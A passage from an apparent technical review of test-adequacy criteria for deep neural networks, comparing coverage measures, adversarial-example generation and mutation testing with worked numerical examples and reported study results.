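PGD did better on seven of the eight networks and changed the pictures less. On MNIST, DeepHunter's largest change to any pixel was more than three times as big as PGD's. That comparison is a little unfair, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. DeepHunter also shifts and rotates pictures, and moving a white stroke two pixels to the side turns some pixels from black to white even though a person reads the same digit.

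The two tools also make different kinds of changes, so the table can't show how much coverage helped or hurt DeepHunter. Measuring that would require a version of DeepHunter with the same shifts, rotations and blurs but no coverage measurement. In a more informative experiment, they altered a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched, and it still fooled every network almost 100% of the time. So an attack can find many failures without exercising many new parts of the network. This fits the suspicion Li and colleagues raised in 2019 that coverage-guided tools find failures through the search rather than through coverage.

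Finding failures is only useful if a developer can act on them, so Yan and colleagues also retrained the networks. They trained one version of each network on coverage-guided examples and another using adversarial training with PGD. The table shows the accuracy of the first house-number network.

| | Ordinary pictures | Coverage-guided pictures | PGD pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 89.7% | 76.1% | 0% |
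| After retraining on coverage-guided pictures | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| After adversarial training with PGD | 85.8% | 71.3% | 46.6% |

Each kind of retraining mostly fixed the kind of failure it used as training data. Retraining on coverage-guided pictures left all the networks that trained properly with almost no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training made networks fairly resistant to PGD, but it lowered accuracy on the coverage-guided pictures for all three house-number networks. The VGG-16 result is unusable because retraining on coverage-guided pictures left the network at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes.

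Retraining on pictures from coverage-guided tools raised the accuracy of all three house-number networks on ordinary pictures by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, while adversarial training lowered it by 3.9 to 6.1 points. A developer who cares more about blurred or tilted house numbers than about attackers might prefer retraining on the tools' pictures. But standard data augmentation also produces blurred and tilted pictures, and the experiment didn't test retraining on randomly blurred and tilted ones, so the gain may have nothing to do with coverage.

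Yan and colleagues thought that retraining on coverage-guided tests didn't protect against gradient attacks, or the reverse, because the two methods alter pictures so differently. Yang and colleagues repeated the work in 2022 with a larger network, higher-resolution pictures and more ways of generating tests. They confirmed that coverage-guided generation was less effective than gradient attacks. To test the explanation, they restricted the coverage-guided tools to smooth changes of the kind that gradient attacks can make, but adversarial training still didn't repair the failures that the tools found. So coverage-guided tools do seem to find failures that gradient attacks don't represent well, and a developer who trains only against gradient attacks will leave those failures in place. However, the replication doesn't show that the tools find these failures because they are guided by coverage.

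### Test suites of equal size

*DeepGauge* didn't compare adding adversarial pictures to a test set with adding ordinary ones. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison for one network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 ordinary pictures, k-multisection coverage was 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial pictures raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.5%. For this criterion and network, the rise that had looked like sensitivity to defects was no larger than the rise from adding ordinary pictures.

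They then ran a much larger study with the size of the suites held fixed. It covered nine networks, including two that steer cars and one that recognises spoken words, and took more than six months of computing. For each network and attack, they made 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, each mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

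The table shows some of the correlations for suites of 1,000. The last two rows are for the same driving network, first with patches covering parts of the camera picture and then with changed lighting.

| Network and attack | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
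| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Driving network, patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Driving network, lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |

Structural coverage rarely reached a moderate correlation, which Chen and colleagues defined as at least 0.4. Across 29 combinations of network and attack, neuron coverage never reached that level, k-multisection coverage reached it once, and strong activation coverage reached it five times. The correlation also depended on the attack. For strong activation coverage on ResNet-20, it was 0.72 under the fast gradient sign method but only 0.14 under Carlini-Wagner. Chen and colleagues explain that the fast gradient sign method doesn't try to keep its changes small, so its images more easily push neurons beyond the range they had in training.

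Surprise coverage did much better. The likelihood-based version had a moderate or stronger correlation on five of the nine networks, and on the driving networks it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues concluded that comparing a network's behaviour on the tests with its behaviour on the training data is more promising than counting the parts the tests exercise.

This verdict is more favourable than those of Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues, who also studied surprise, mainly because Chen and colleagues asked an easier question. They checked whether a suite with more adversarial inputs scores higher, whereas the earlier two groups checked whether coverage correlates with a network's robustness. Adversarial inputs are often unfamiliar to the network, so a good result for surprise is expected. It shows that the measure can detect many attacks, but not that a suite with high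 surprise coverage will improve a network or find more distinct faults.

The good result also depends on the upper limit for surprise, which the tester has to choose. Chen and colleagues first set it at the highest surprise of any test input, so that every input counted. When they lowered it to leave out the most surprising 10%, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for LeNet-5 under Carlini-Wagner and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. Nobody has a rule for where to put the limit, and a tester who set it slightly too low would prefer the wrong suites.

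Even with the higher limit, surprise coverage failed on the harder collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Chen and colleagues think this is because the surprise score depends on the class the network predicts, which is often wrong on these collections. On VGG-16, many adversarial pictures were more surprising than ordinary ones but added little coverage, because their scores were so close together that they fell into the same few buckets.

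### Unaltered pictures

A bank testing a cheque reader mostly wants to find ordinary digits that it misreads. Chen and colleagues also built test suites from natural inputs alone and measured how coverage correlated with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. About 74% of the correlations were not significant, 21% were weakly positive and 5% were negative. Neither structural nor surprise coverage had a moderate or strong correlation with the share of errors.

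They attribute this to the small number of failures among natural inputs. That is plausible for LeNet-5, which misclassifies about 13 digits in 1,000, but VGG-19 misclassifies about 35% of ImageNet pictures, and its failures were also no more than weakly related to coverage. A better reason for caution is that random suites of the same size differ little from one another, as critics of similar experiments on ordinary code have pointed out. A tester who built a suite for high coverage could get a larger difference than any among random suites.

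In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2023), Aghababaeyan et al. tried to count distinct faults instead of failures. They grouped misclassified images with similar features into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. By this count, a test suite in which the network misreads fifty sevens with crossbars might find one fault, while a suite in which it misreads a seven with a crossbar, a faint four and a slanted nine might find three.

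On four collections of pictures and five networks, they found that the existing coverage criteria were a poor guide to how many of these clusters a suite would reach. A measure of variety in the pictures' features was a much better guide and took less time to compute. The clusters are only an estimate of the faults, because pictures that look alike can fail for different reasons. The comparison may also favour the variety measure, since it and the clusters both depend on the pictures' features. That would exaggerate its lead over coverage, but it wouldn't explain why coverage predicted the number of clusters so poorly.

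## Can coverage be redefined to suit neural networks?

The early criteria may have performed poorly because they counted single neurons, and coverage could still work for neural networks. Researchers have since proposed measuring the joint behaviour of a whole layer, the links between neurons, and features of the pictures.

### Neural Coverage

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021, published at a software-engineering conference in 2023), Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a criterion called Neural Coverage, which treats a layer, rather than a neuron, as the smallest unit. They argue that a neuron, unlike a program statement that doesn't run, affects the answer even when its output is below the threshold. The outputs of neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, which a criterion that checks neurons one by one cannot detect.

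Neural Coverage's designers set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Four concern what it measures. It should use the exact outputs of neurons instead of sorting them into "on" and "off", and it should reflect how neurons vary together, how a layer's outputs are distributed, and where those outputs are dense or sparse. The other four are practical. A criterion should be able to use the training data, run as matrix arithmetic (which graphics processors do quickly), update with little computation as each new test arrives, and need no settings from the tester. By the designers' own assessment, Neural Coverage meets all eight requirements and none of the twelve earlier criteria does, which is unsurprising because they wrote both the requirements and the criterion.

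Neural Coverage starts from the variance of each neuron, which measures how widely its output spreads over the test inputs, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two neurons vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all of these and divides by the number of entries. It then adds up the layers:

$$\text{NLC}(T) = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)\right|$$

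When $i = j$, the covariance is the neuron's variance. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two pictures give them the activations (1, 1) and (3, 3). Each neuron has a variance of 1, and their covariance is also 1, so all four entries are 1 and the layer's score is 4/4 = 1. Two nearly identical pictures would score close to 0.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the score reflects variety by comparing a standard test set with sets made by adding faint random noise to only 100 of its pictures. They expected the standard set to score highest, even against a noisy set ten times its size. The table shows how much each set added to the training data's coverage for a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10.

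| Criterion | 10,000 test pictures | 10,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures | 100,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| Distance-based surprise (new buckets) | 146 | 307 | 426 |
| Neural Coverage | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Neural Coverage was the only criterion that gave the expected order for all six image classifiers and for a network that classifies film reviews. The older criteria mostly gave the highest score to the largest set, although it contained only 100 different pictures.

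Neural Coverage also rose more for adversarial examples than for the test set. On the same network, the test set added 1.0, examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack added 2.4, and examples from projected gradient descent added 22.9. Strong activation coverage rose for adversarial examples too, so Yuan and colleagues checked whether failures or only the altered pixels caused the increase. They altered 1,000 test pictures in the style of each attack without changing the network's answers. The pictures with Carlini-Wagner changes raised strong activation coverage more than the whole test set of 10,000 did, but they raised Neural Coverage by only 0.13.

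The most useful experiment used Neural Coverage to guide a fuzzer that shifts, rotates, blurs and recolours pictures, keeping those that raise the coverage score. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 pictures the fuzzer produced, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 randomly altered pictures. On ImageNet, the figures were 9,975 and 6,448.

The random baseline is weak, because the guided fuzzer could try up to 50 alterations for each picture it kept, while the random version kept the first. The results include a better, unplanned comparison. On ImageNet, nearly every picture has its own top-k pattern, so a fuzzer guided by top-k patterns accepts almost any alteration within the permitted limits. It found 7,190 failures in 10,000 pictures, far fewer than the fuzzer guided by Neural Coverage. So Neural Coverage does seem to help a fuzzer find failures, whether or not it measures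 how thorough a test suite is.

### Does the score behave like coverage?

Kim and colleagues say the fuzzing study is properly designed, but dispute that Neural Coverage is a coverage criterion. They start from the rule that adding a test should never lower the score. Suppose two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the variance of its activations is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

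Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and dealt with it by ignoring any input that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests:

| Order of the tests | After the first two | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, then +5, −5 | 100 | 100 (last two ignored) |
| +5, −5, then +10, −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test sets 20 times and measured Neural Coverage each time. The lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These differences are too small to overturn the comparison with noisy copies, where the scores differed by a factor of two or more. But they could easily change which of two similar test suites scores higher, and a tester deciding whether to add another hundred pictures has to compare similar suites.

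Neural Coverage also has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues defended this in their original paper, arguing that coverage of a network isn't simply "covered" or "not covered", that nobody can yet eliminate wrong predictions, and that developers should push the score as high as they can. That is reasonable advice for a fuzzer, which only uses the score to compare one picture with another. As Kim and colleagues point out, it doesn't help a developer decide when to stop testing.

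Another problem with Neural Coverage is that its way of combining layers lets one layer dominate the total. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total on every network they measured, so the other layers, more than fifty of them in ResNet-50, together supplied less than 11%. Variance grows with the square of a neuron's output, so a layer with larger outputs can outweigh the rest. The rescaling that lowered neuron coverage without changing a network's behaviour would affect this score too, because multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its variance by 100.

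The last layer may well be the most informative, but a tester who wanted only that layer could have measured it directly. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting a separate score for each layer, as coverage tools for ordinary code do for each file. The drawback is that one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so the two can't be ranked overall.

### The determinant as a replacement

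Adding up absolute values also discards much of the information in the covariances. Kim and colleagues give an example of two three-neuron layers that get the same Neural Coverage score because their covariance entries have the same total, 16. In one layer, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In the other, the first varies with the third, and the second is independent of both.

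They propose using the determinant of the table of covariances instead, which measures the volume the activations fill. The determinants of their two layers are 56 and 48. The difference is clearer in the two-neuron layer above, whose original pictures gave activations of (1, 1) and (3, 3). Suppose a tester adds two more pictures, with activations of (1, 3) and (3, 1), so that the neurons no longer always move together.

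| Pictures | Variances | Covariance | Neural Coverage formula | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (3, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same two, with (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The larger suite makes the network behave in more ways, but the Neural Coverage formula gives it half the smaller suite's score, whereas the determinant rises from 0 to 1. Rescaling a neuron also multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every suite, so rescaling can't change which of two suites scores higher on that neuron's layer.

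The determinant is slower to compute. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can still fall when a tester adds tests and that it still has no maximum. It is also exactly zero if any neuron in the layer gives the same output for every picture, or if the layer has at least as many neurons as the suite has pictures. For a layer of 2,000 neurons, every suite of 1,000 pictures would score zero. Kim and colleagues argue for the determinant on mathematical grounds and report no experiment showing that it predicts faults better.

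### Is the larger test set really the stronger one?

The experiments with noisy and harmlessly altered pictures depend on knowing in advance which test set should score higher. Kim and colleagues deny that anyone can know this. They point out that the harmless alterations move each picture closer to the boundary where the network would change its answer, which may make the pictures better at revealing faults.

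They checked this with 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, made with DeepCrime, a tool that plants mistakes developers typically make. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants and the altered pictures killed 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are a stronger test. Kim and colleagues also describe altering the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 of its 10,000 pictures and relied partly on that difference in size. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that harmless alterations add nothing to a test.

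The challenge to the noisy copies is less convincing. Kim and colleagues found that noisy copies of 100 random pictures produced almost the same average distribution of activations as the full test set, while copies of 100 similar pictures produced a much more different one. So 100 well-spread pictures can match a large set on average, but an average can easily miss rare cases. Someone testing a digit classifier would surely prefer 10,000 different digits to noisy copies of 100 digits, because the larger set is more likely to include a seven written with a bar, so a criterion that scores the noisy copies higher has a real weakness.

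### Links, paths and neurons that generalise

Other redesigns still measure individual neurons but take into account each neuron's role in the network. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) briefly describes one that combines a neuron's output with the weights on its outgoing connections. If it multiplies them, scaling the output up and those weights down by the same factor doesn't change the result.

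The same paper describes DeepPath, an early family of path-based criteria that treats the network as a graph of neurons and connections and counts the paths through it. Neuron path coverage is more selective. According to Yuan and colleagues, it uses a method for explaining a network's answers to find the critical neurons in each layer, and joins these into a path. It then compares paths by distance and counts how many ranges of distance the tests reach.

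This addresses the problem of the clown that a network mistakes for a car. If the nose neuron and the red neuron are both critical to the answer, the clown's path includes a combination that neither an ordinary face nor a red car would produce. However, the tester needs the network's weights and gradients. The explanation method also works only for networks that predict a label or value, not those that generate pictures.

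Causal coverage uses statistical tests of independence to work out which neurons affect which others. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, it then examines which of these links the test inputs can falsify. In principle this is a better version of what the MC/DC criteria attempted, because sign-sign coverage can credit an effect to a neuron that didn't cause it.

DeepKnowledge, by Missaoui and colleagues, counts only neurons whose responses stay similar when the data changes. The researchers reason that these neurons matter most when a network receives unfamiliar inputs, so testers should focus more on them. The method needs the training data and a second dataset that differs from it. For a network that detects pedestrians, the second dataset might show people partly hidden behind cars.

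For each picture, DeepKnowledge finds the most active neuron in the network and records how active it was. This gives each neuron a profile of the pictures it responds to most, one for each collection. A standard measure called the Hellinger distance then compares the two profiles, $p$ and $q$:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, so a low value suggests that the neuron has carried over what it learned. The method groups each chosen neuron's activations into clusters and measures how many combinations of clusters the tests reach. For example, three neurons with two clusters each give eight combinations.

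A neuron that is never the most active one in one of the collections has no profile there, and Missaoui and colleagues give it a distance of 0. A neuron whose profile didn't change also gets 0, so the selection has to separate the two cases somehow.

They report improvements of up to 10 percentage points over other criteria in detecting adversarial attacks on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR. They also treat a difference in coverage between ordinary and adversarial pictures as a sign that the criterion reflects defects. As with DeepGauge, that provides little evidence about ordinary errors.

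### Covering the inputs instead of the network

Testers of ordinary software often ignore the code and work from a description of the inputs. For a booking system, they might list the kinds of ticket, payment and customer, then test combinations. Nobody has such a list for handwritten digits, so input-space criteria use a second neural network to learn one from the training pictures.

The second network is a variational autoencoder, which operates independently of the network under test. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each picture into a few numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from them. The rebuilt picture can resemble the original only if the numbers capture the main ways pictures differ, such as the shape, slant and thickness of a digit.

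Byun and colleagues divide each of the $d$ numbers into $k$ ranges, with an equal share of the training pictures in each range. This divides the space into $k^d$ cells, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test picture:

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{cells with at least one test picture}}{k^d}$$

They illustrate this on MNIST with two numbers, each divided into ten ranges, which gives 100 cells. A suite of 45 digits, from which they deliberately left out every 2 and 6, covers 34 of them. The decoder can turn an empty cell back into a picture. Some empty cells produce 2s and 6s, and another produces a 0 in a style the suite lacks. So the criterion gives the tester an example of what is missing, which neuron coverage can't do.

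Two numbers are too few to describe handwriting well, and each additional number multiplies the number of cells. Byun and colleagues used seven numbers with either five or six ranges each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A suite of 10,000 pictures can cover at most 12.8% of the 78,125 cells, or 3.6% of the 279,936.

### A worked example with shapes

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) tried to solve this problem and several others in *Input Distribution Coverage*. They criticize the short paper in which Byun and Rayadurgam first proposed the idea because it counts every combination, which on some collections would mean about $10^{81}$ cells. They also object that it counts pictures outside the training distribution, combinations that can't occur, and numbers that carry no information.

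Their worked example uses small pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and a suite of four tests.

1. A filter rejects inputs that are unlike the training data. One of the four pictures is completely black, so the filter removes it.
2. The encoder turns each remaining picture into ten numbers. Five of them hardly change from one picture to the next, so the method drops them. The other five roughly correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape.
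3. The method checks that each picture lies in the region where 99.99% of the learned distribution falls. All three do.
4. It divides each of the five numbers into four equally likely ranges, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 feature values.
5. The three pictures cover 11 of the 20 values, so coverage is 55%.
6. The tester picks numbers from the nine missing values and runs them through the decoder. Two new pictures are enough to bring coverage to 100%.

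Covering single values is easy, so a tester can ask for pairs or triples of values instead. Leaving aside combinations that can't occur, the number of possible combinations of $t$ values is

$$\binom{d}{t} \times k^t$$

For eight numbers, 20 ranges and triples, this comes to 56 × 8,000 = 448,000. One picture covers 56 of them, so full coverage needs at least 8,000 pictures. That is a lot, but covering every combination of all eight numbers would take at least $20^8$ pictures, or more than 25 billion.

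The method removes a troublesome setting, the neuron threshold, but adds others. Dola and colleagues chose 20 ranges because that keeps the standard test sets below about 80% coverage, which leaves room to measure improvement. With five ranges, the same test sets would have higher coverage, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

### Evidence for the input-space criteria

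Dola and colleagues designed one experiment to separate variety from quantity. They started with a set of shapes and added either pictures with a new feature, such as a new rotation, or nine times as many pictures with features already in the set. A good measure of variety should respond mainly to the new feature. They report that their criterion measures this variety effectively and is more sensitive to tests from different generators than neuron-based criteria are. They also report that it correlates positively with the number of failing inputs in a suite. The correlation is most useful for suites of equal size.

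Byun and colleagues made a more direct comparison on nine networks. They drew suites of up to 10,000 pictures from a large pool, keeping a picture only if it raised coverage. The table compares the share of failures in suites chosen by their criterion with the share in random suites. Each range covers three networks of the same kind.

| Task | Chosen by input-space coverage | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
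| Handwritten digits | 7.1% to 7.7% | 11.0% to 11.5% |
| Steering a car | 30.9% to 65.0% | 16.0% to 17.4% |

Selecting images by coverage helped a great deal in the driving task, found about as many failures as random selection on CIFAR-10, and did worse than random selection on digits. In the driving task, the pool of images was collected under different conditions from the training data, so it contained more of the unusual images that the criterion selects.

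Its suites were also better balanced in the driving task. On the scale where 1 means the same mix of steering angles as in the training data, they scored between 0.76 and 0.81, while random suites scored about 0.64. The criterion may therefore be a good way to collect representative tests. When the chosen pictures were used for retraining, however, it did slightly worse on average than the criteria based on neurons.

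Because the criterion ignores the network, a developer can retrain the digit classifier every day without measuring coverage again, and rescaling a neuron doesn't change the coverage. But if one version of the classifier is weak on slanted sevens and another on faint fours, the criterion selects the same tests for both. Gaps in the training data also become gaps in the criterion. If the training set has no barred sevens, nothing trains the autoencoder to learn a feature for the bar, and the filter may reject barred sevens as unusual.

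### Features from interpretability research

Interpretability offers a possible unit of coverage between the neuron and the picture. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of features. There are many features, but only a few are active for any one input. Ideally, each has a meaning that a person can recognise. If a tester knew that one feature stood for the bar on a seven and that no test had activated it, they could easily add a test that did.

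*Less is Enough* (2026) measures coverage in almost this way for language models. It calculates what share of the task-relevant features activated by at least one example in a reference collection are also activated by a generated collection. This is neuron coverage with learned features in place of neurons. The paper uses this measure to make synthetic data more varied, not to judge whether a test suite is good enough.

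A coverage percentage needs a settled list of things to cover, and sparse autoencoders don't seem to provide one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found some that the smaller ones had missed. They also found that single features often break down into simpler ones. A test suite could therefore cover every feature of a small autoencoder but miss some features of a larger one for the same network. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task, so the tester would also need to report the autoencoder's size.

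The meaning of a feature is uncertain too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature may predict a text's sentiment even if the model doesn't use it to judge sentiment, and that prediction and use need different tests. Finding the same feature in another autoencoder doesn't settle what it means. A test that activates a "sentiment" feature may therefore not examine how the model judges sentiment.

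### Tests by other researchers

In an independent study, Kim and colleagues closely examined the stability of the Neural Coverage score and the assumptions behind the original experiments. They didn't measure whether test suites with higher Neural Coverage kill more mutants, which would be the most direct test of its value.

Surprise coverage has had a more useful independent test. Byun and colleagues found that when they selected digit pictures using the better of two distance-based versions, 20.7% to 26.6% of the pictures caused failures, about twice the rate for random selection. On one of the three CIFAR-10 networks, it did no better than random selection. The pool also included deliberately corrupted pictures, which may be easy to detect with a measure of unfamiliarity.

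Researchers comparing criteria often leave out newer ones for practical reasons. Yuan and colleagues omitted path coverage because it needs access to the network's weights and doesn't work on networks that generate images. Dola and colleagues didn't run the earlier input-space method they criticized, and preferred methods with ready-made code. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists input distribution coverage in its review but appears to leave it out of its experiments.

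Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on many kinds of fault, with artificial ones standing in until there are enough real ones.

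## Do artificial faults stand in for real ones?

Researchers plant artificial faults because reproducible real ones are scarce. This works if test suites that catch the artificial faults also catch real ones. For ordinary code, most studies suggest they do. For neural networks, the first direct comparison appeared in December 2025, seven years after the first tools for mutating them.

### Mutation testing for ordinary code

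A mutation operator is a rule for making a small change to a program. The table shows five mutants of the corrected zero counter, which starts its loop at 0. The right answer for the list [4, 6, 0] is 1.

| Mutant | Its answer for [4, 6, 0] | Killed? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the loop at 1 | 1 | No |
| Counts numbers that are zero or less | 1 | No |
| Counts numbers that are not zero | 2 | Yes |
| Adds 2 for each zero | 2 | Yes |
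| Drops any minus sign before comparing with zero | 1 | No |

The last mutant gives the right count for every possible list, so no test can kill it. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants that are not equivalent}}$$

The list [4, 6, 0] kills two of the other four mutants, so it scores 50%. Adding the list [0, −3] kills the remaining two and raises the score to 100%. In practice, testers have to estimate which mutants are equivalent, because no program can decide this in every case.

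Mutation testing depends on two assumptions, which Panichella and Liem (2021) describe and then question in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes to it resemble their mistakes. The coupling effect hypothesis holds that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complex ones.

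Coupling is only a tendency. If a programmer starts the loop at 1 and also counts negative numbers as zeros, the two lists above miss the combination, though they catch either mistake alone. For [0, −3], the program skips the 0 and wrongly counts the −3, so it still returns the correct count, 1.

For ordinary code, the evidence is better for the coupling hypothesis than for the competent programmer hypothesis. Besides the Google study, *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites work on Java projects in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real faults. But it also cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that even chains of several mutations fail to reproduce most real faults. Mutants can therefore be useful for judging tests even if they don't look much like real mistakes.

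### Two ways to make a faulty network

Post-training mutation changes a network that has already been trained. The best-known tool, DeepMutation++, has eight operators for networks like the digit classifier. They add noise to weights, shuffle a neuron's weights, silence a neuron, flip the sign of a neuron's activation, swap two neurons, or remove, add or copy a layer. By default, the tool discards any mutant whose accuracy falls below 90% of the original's.

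Some of these changes are far too strong and others do nothing. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used each operator to make 20 mutants of the same digit classifier. They then counted the training pictures that some of the 20 mutants classified correctly and others didn't. Flipping signs produced this split on 99.97% of the pictures. Removing a layer produced it on none, because the tool could remove only layers that have no effect after training.

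Their own tool, MuFF, weakens some of the weights by a fraction $\lambda$ that it can adjust finely:

$$w' = w\,(1 - \lambda)$$

In the small network from earlier, the output for "7" is 2P + Q and the output for "1" is P + 2Q. Suppose, for example, that a mutant weakens only the weight from P to "7". The table shows the mutant's answers for an unclear seven (P = 0.9, Q = 0.6) and a clear one (P = 1, Q = 0).

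| $\lambda$ | Unclear seven: outputs for "7" and "1" | Answer | Clear seven: outputs for "7" and "1" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 and 2.10 | 7 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 and 2.10 | 7 | 1.8 and 1.0 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 2.04 and 2.10 | 1 | 1.6 and 1.0 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.60 and 2.10 | 1 | 0.0 and 1.0 | 1 |

At $\lambda$ = 1, either picture kills the mutant, so the mutant can't show which picture is the better test. At $\lambda$ = 0.2, only the unclear seven kills it. MuFF therefore searches for a change that is just strong enough for the training data to kill the mutant.

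Pre-training mutation puts a fault in the training data or the training code and trains the network again. DeepCrime, the main tool, has 24 operators drawn from three studies of real faults. They mislabel some pictures, delete part of the training data, lower the learning rate, or swap one loss function for another. These faults resemble mistakes developers make, but every mutant requires new training.

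### Deciding whether a test suite has killed a mutant

For ordinary code, one test with a different result is enough to kill a mutant. This rule fails when the network has to be retrained, because retraining changes some answers even without a planted fault. Kim and colleagues applied their harmless layer removal to 20 separately trained digit classifiers, and the 20 resulting networks disagreed on 0.99% of the training pictures, or about 600 of the 60,000. Under the one-test rule, a suite with any of those pictures could count a healthy network as a killed mutant.

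DeepCrime therefore trains the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times, and compares the two sets of accuracies on the test suite. The suite kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and the effect size is at least 0.5. The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread between training runs:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of originals} - \text{mean accuracy of mutants}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

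This threshold is very low for a digit classifier. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 healthy classifiers for *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*. Their accuracy averaged 99.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points, so an effect size of 0.5 is a gap of 0.03 points, or three pictures in 10,000. When 20 networks are compared with 20 others, a gap of about four pictures in 10,000 is statistically significant. A bank with a single trained network could never notice such a small difference.

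The verdict also depends on which 20 networks the tester trains. Tambon and colleagues trained another 200 networks for each of five mutants made by removing part of the training data. They repeatedly drew 20 healthy networks and 20 of a mutant's networks, and applied DeepCrime's rule each time.

| Training data removed | Comparisons in which the rule declared a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
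| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the first row is about what we would expect, since a significance threshold of 0.05 produces false alarms about 5% of the time. The middle rows are a bigger problem, because two testers with the same code, data and test suite could easily reach opposite verdicts. In the networks that DeepCrime's designers published, for example, the test suite killed the mutant that had lost 9.29% of its data by their rule, but not the one that had lost 12.38%.

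Tambon and colleagues propose reporting how likely a kill is, instead of a yes or no. If $k$ out of $N$ comparisons declare a kill, and the tester starts with no opinion about the true probability $\pi$, then the tester's belief about it becomes

$$\pi \sim \text{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + N - k)$$

With 45 kills in 100 comparisons, the average of this distribution is 46/102, or about 45%. The method also repeats the calculation on resampled versions of the set of networks and averages the results, because all the comparisons draw on the same limited set. It then checks whether the outcome is closer to "always killed" or "never killed". The mutants with 9.29% and 12.38% of their data removed were both exactly in between, so they now get the same verdict.

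This is a more honest answer, but it makes the slower kind of mutation testing even slower. The main experiments used 200 trained networks per mutant, while DeepCrime uses 20.

The mutation score depends on the formula, even when everyone agrees on the kills. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four pictures, of a 3, a 5, another 3 and a 7. One mutant misreads the first two pictures, and another misreads all four. The suite has killed both mutants, so the classical score is 100%. An earlier tool, DeepMutation, counts the distinct digits that each mutant misreads, out of ten, which gives (2 + 3)/(2 × 10), or 25%. A third formula averages the share of mutants that each picture kills, which gives 75%.

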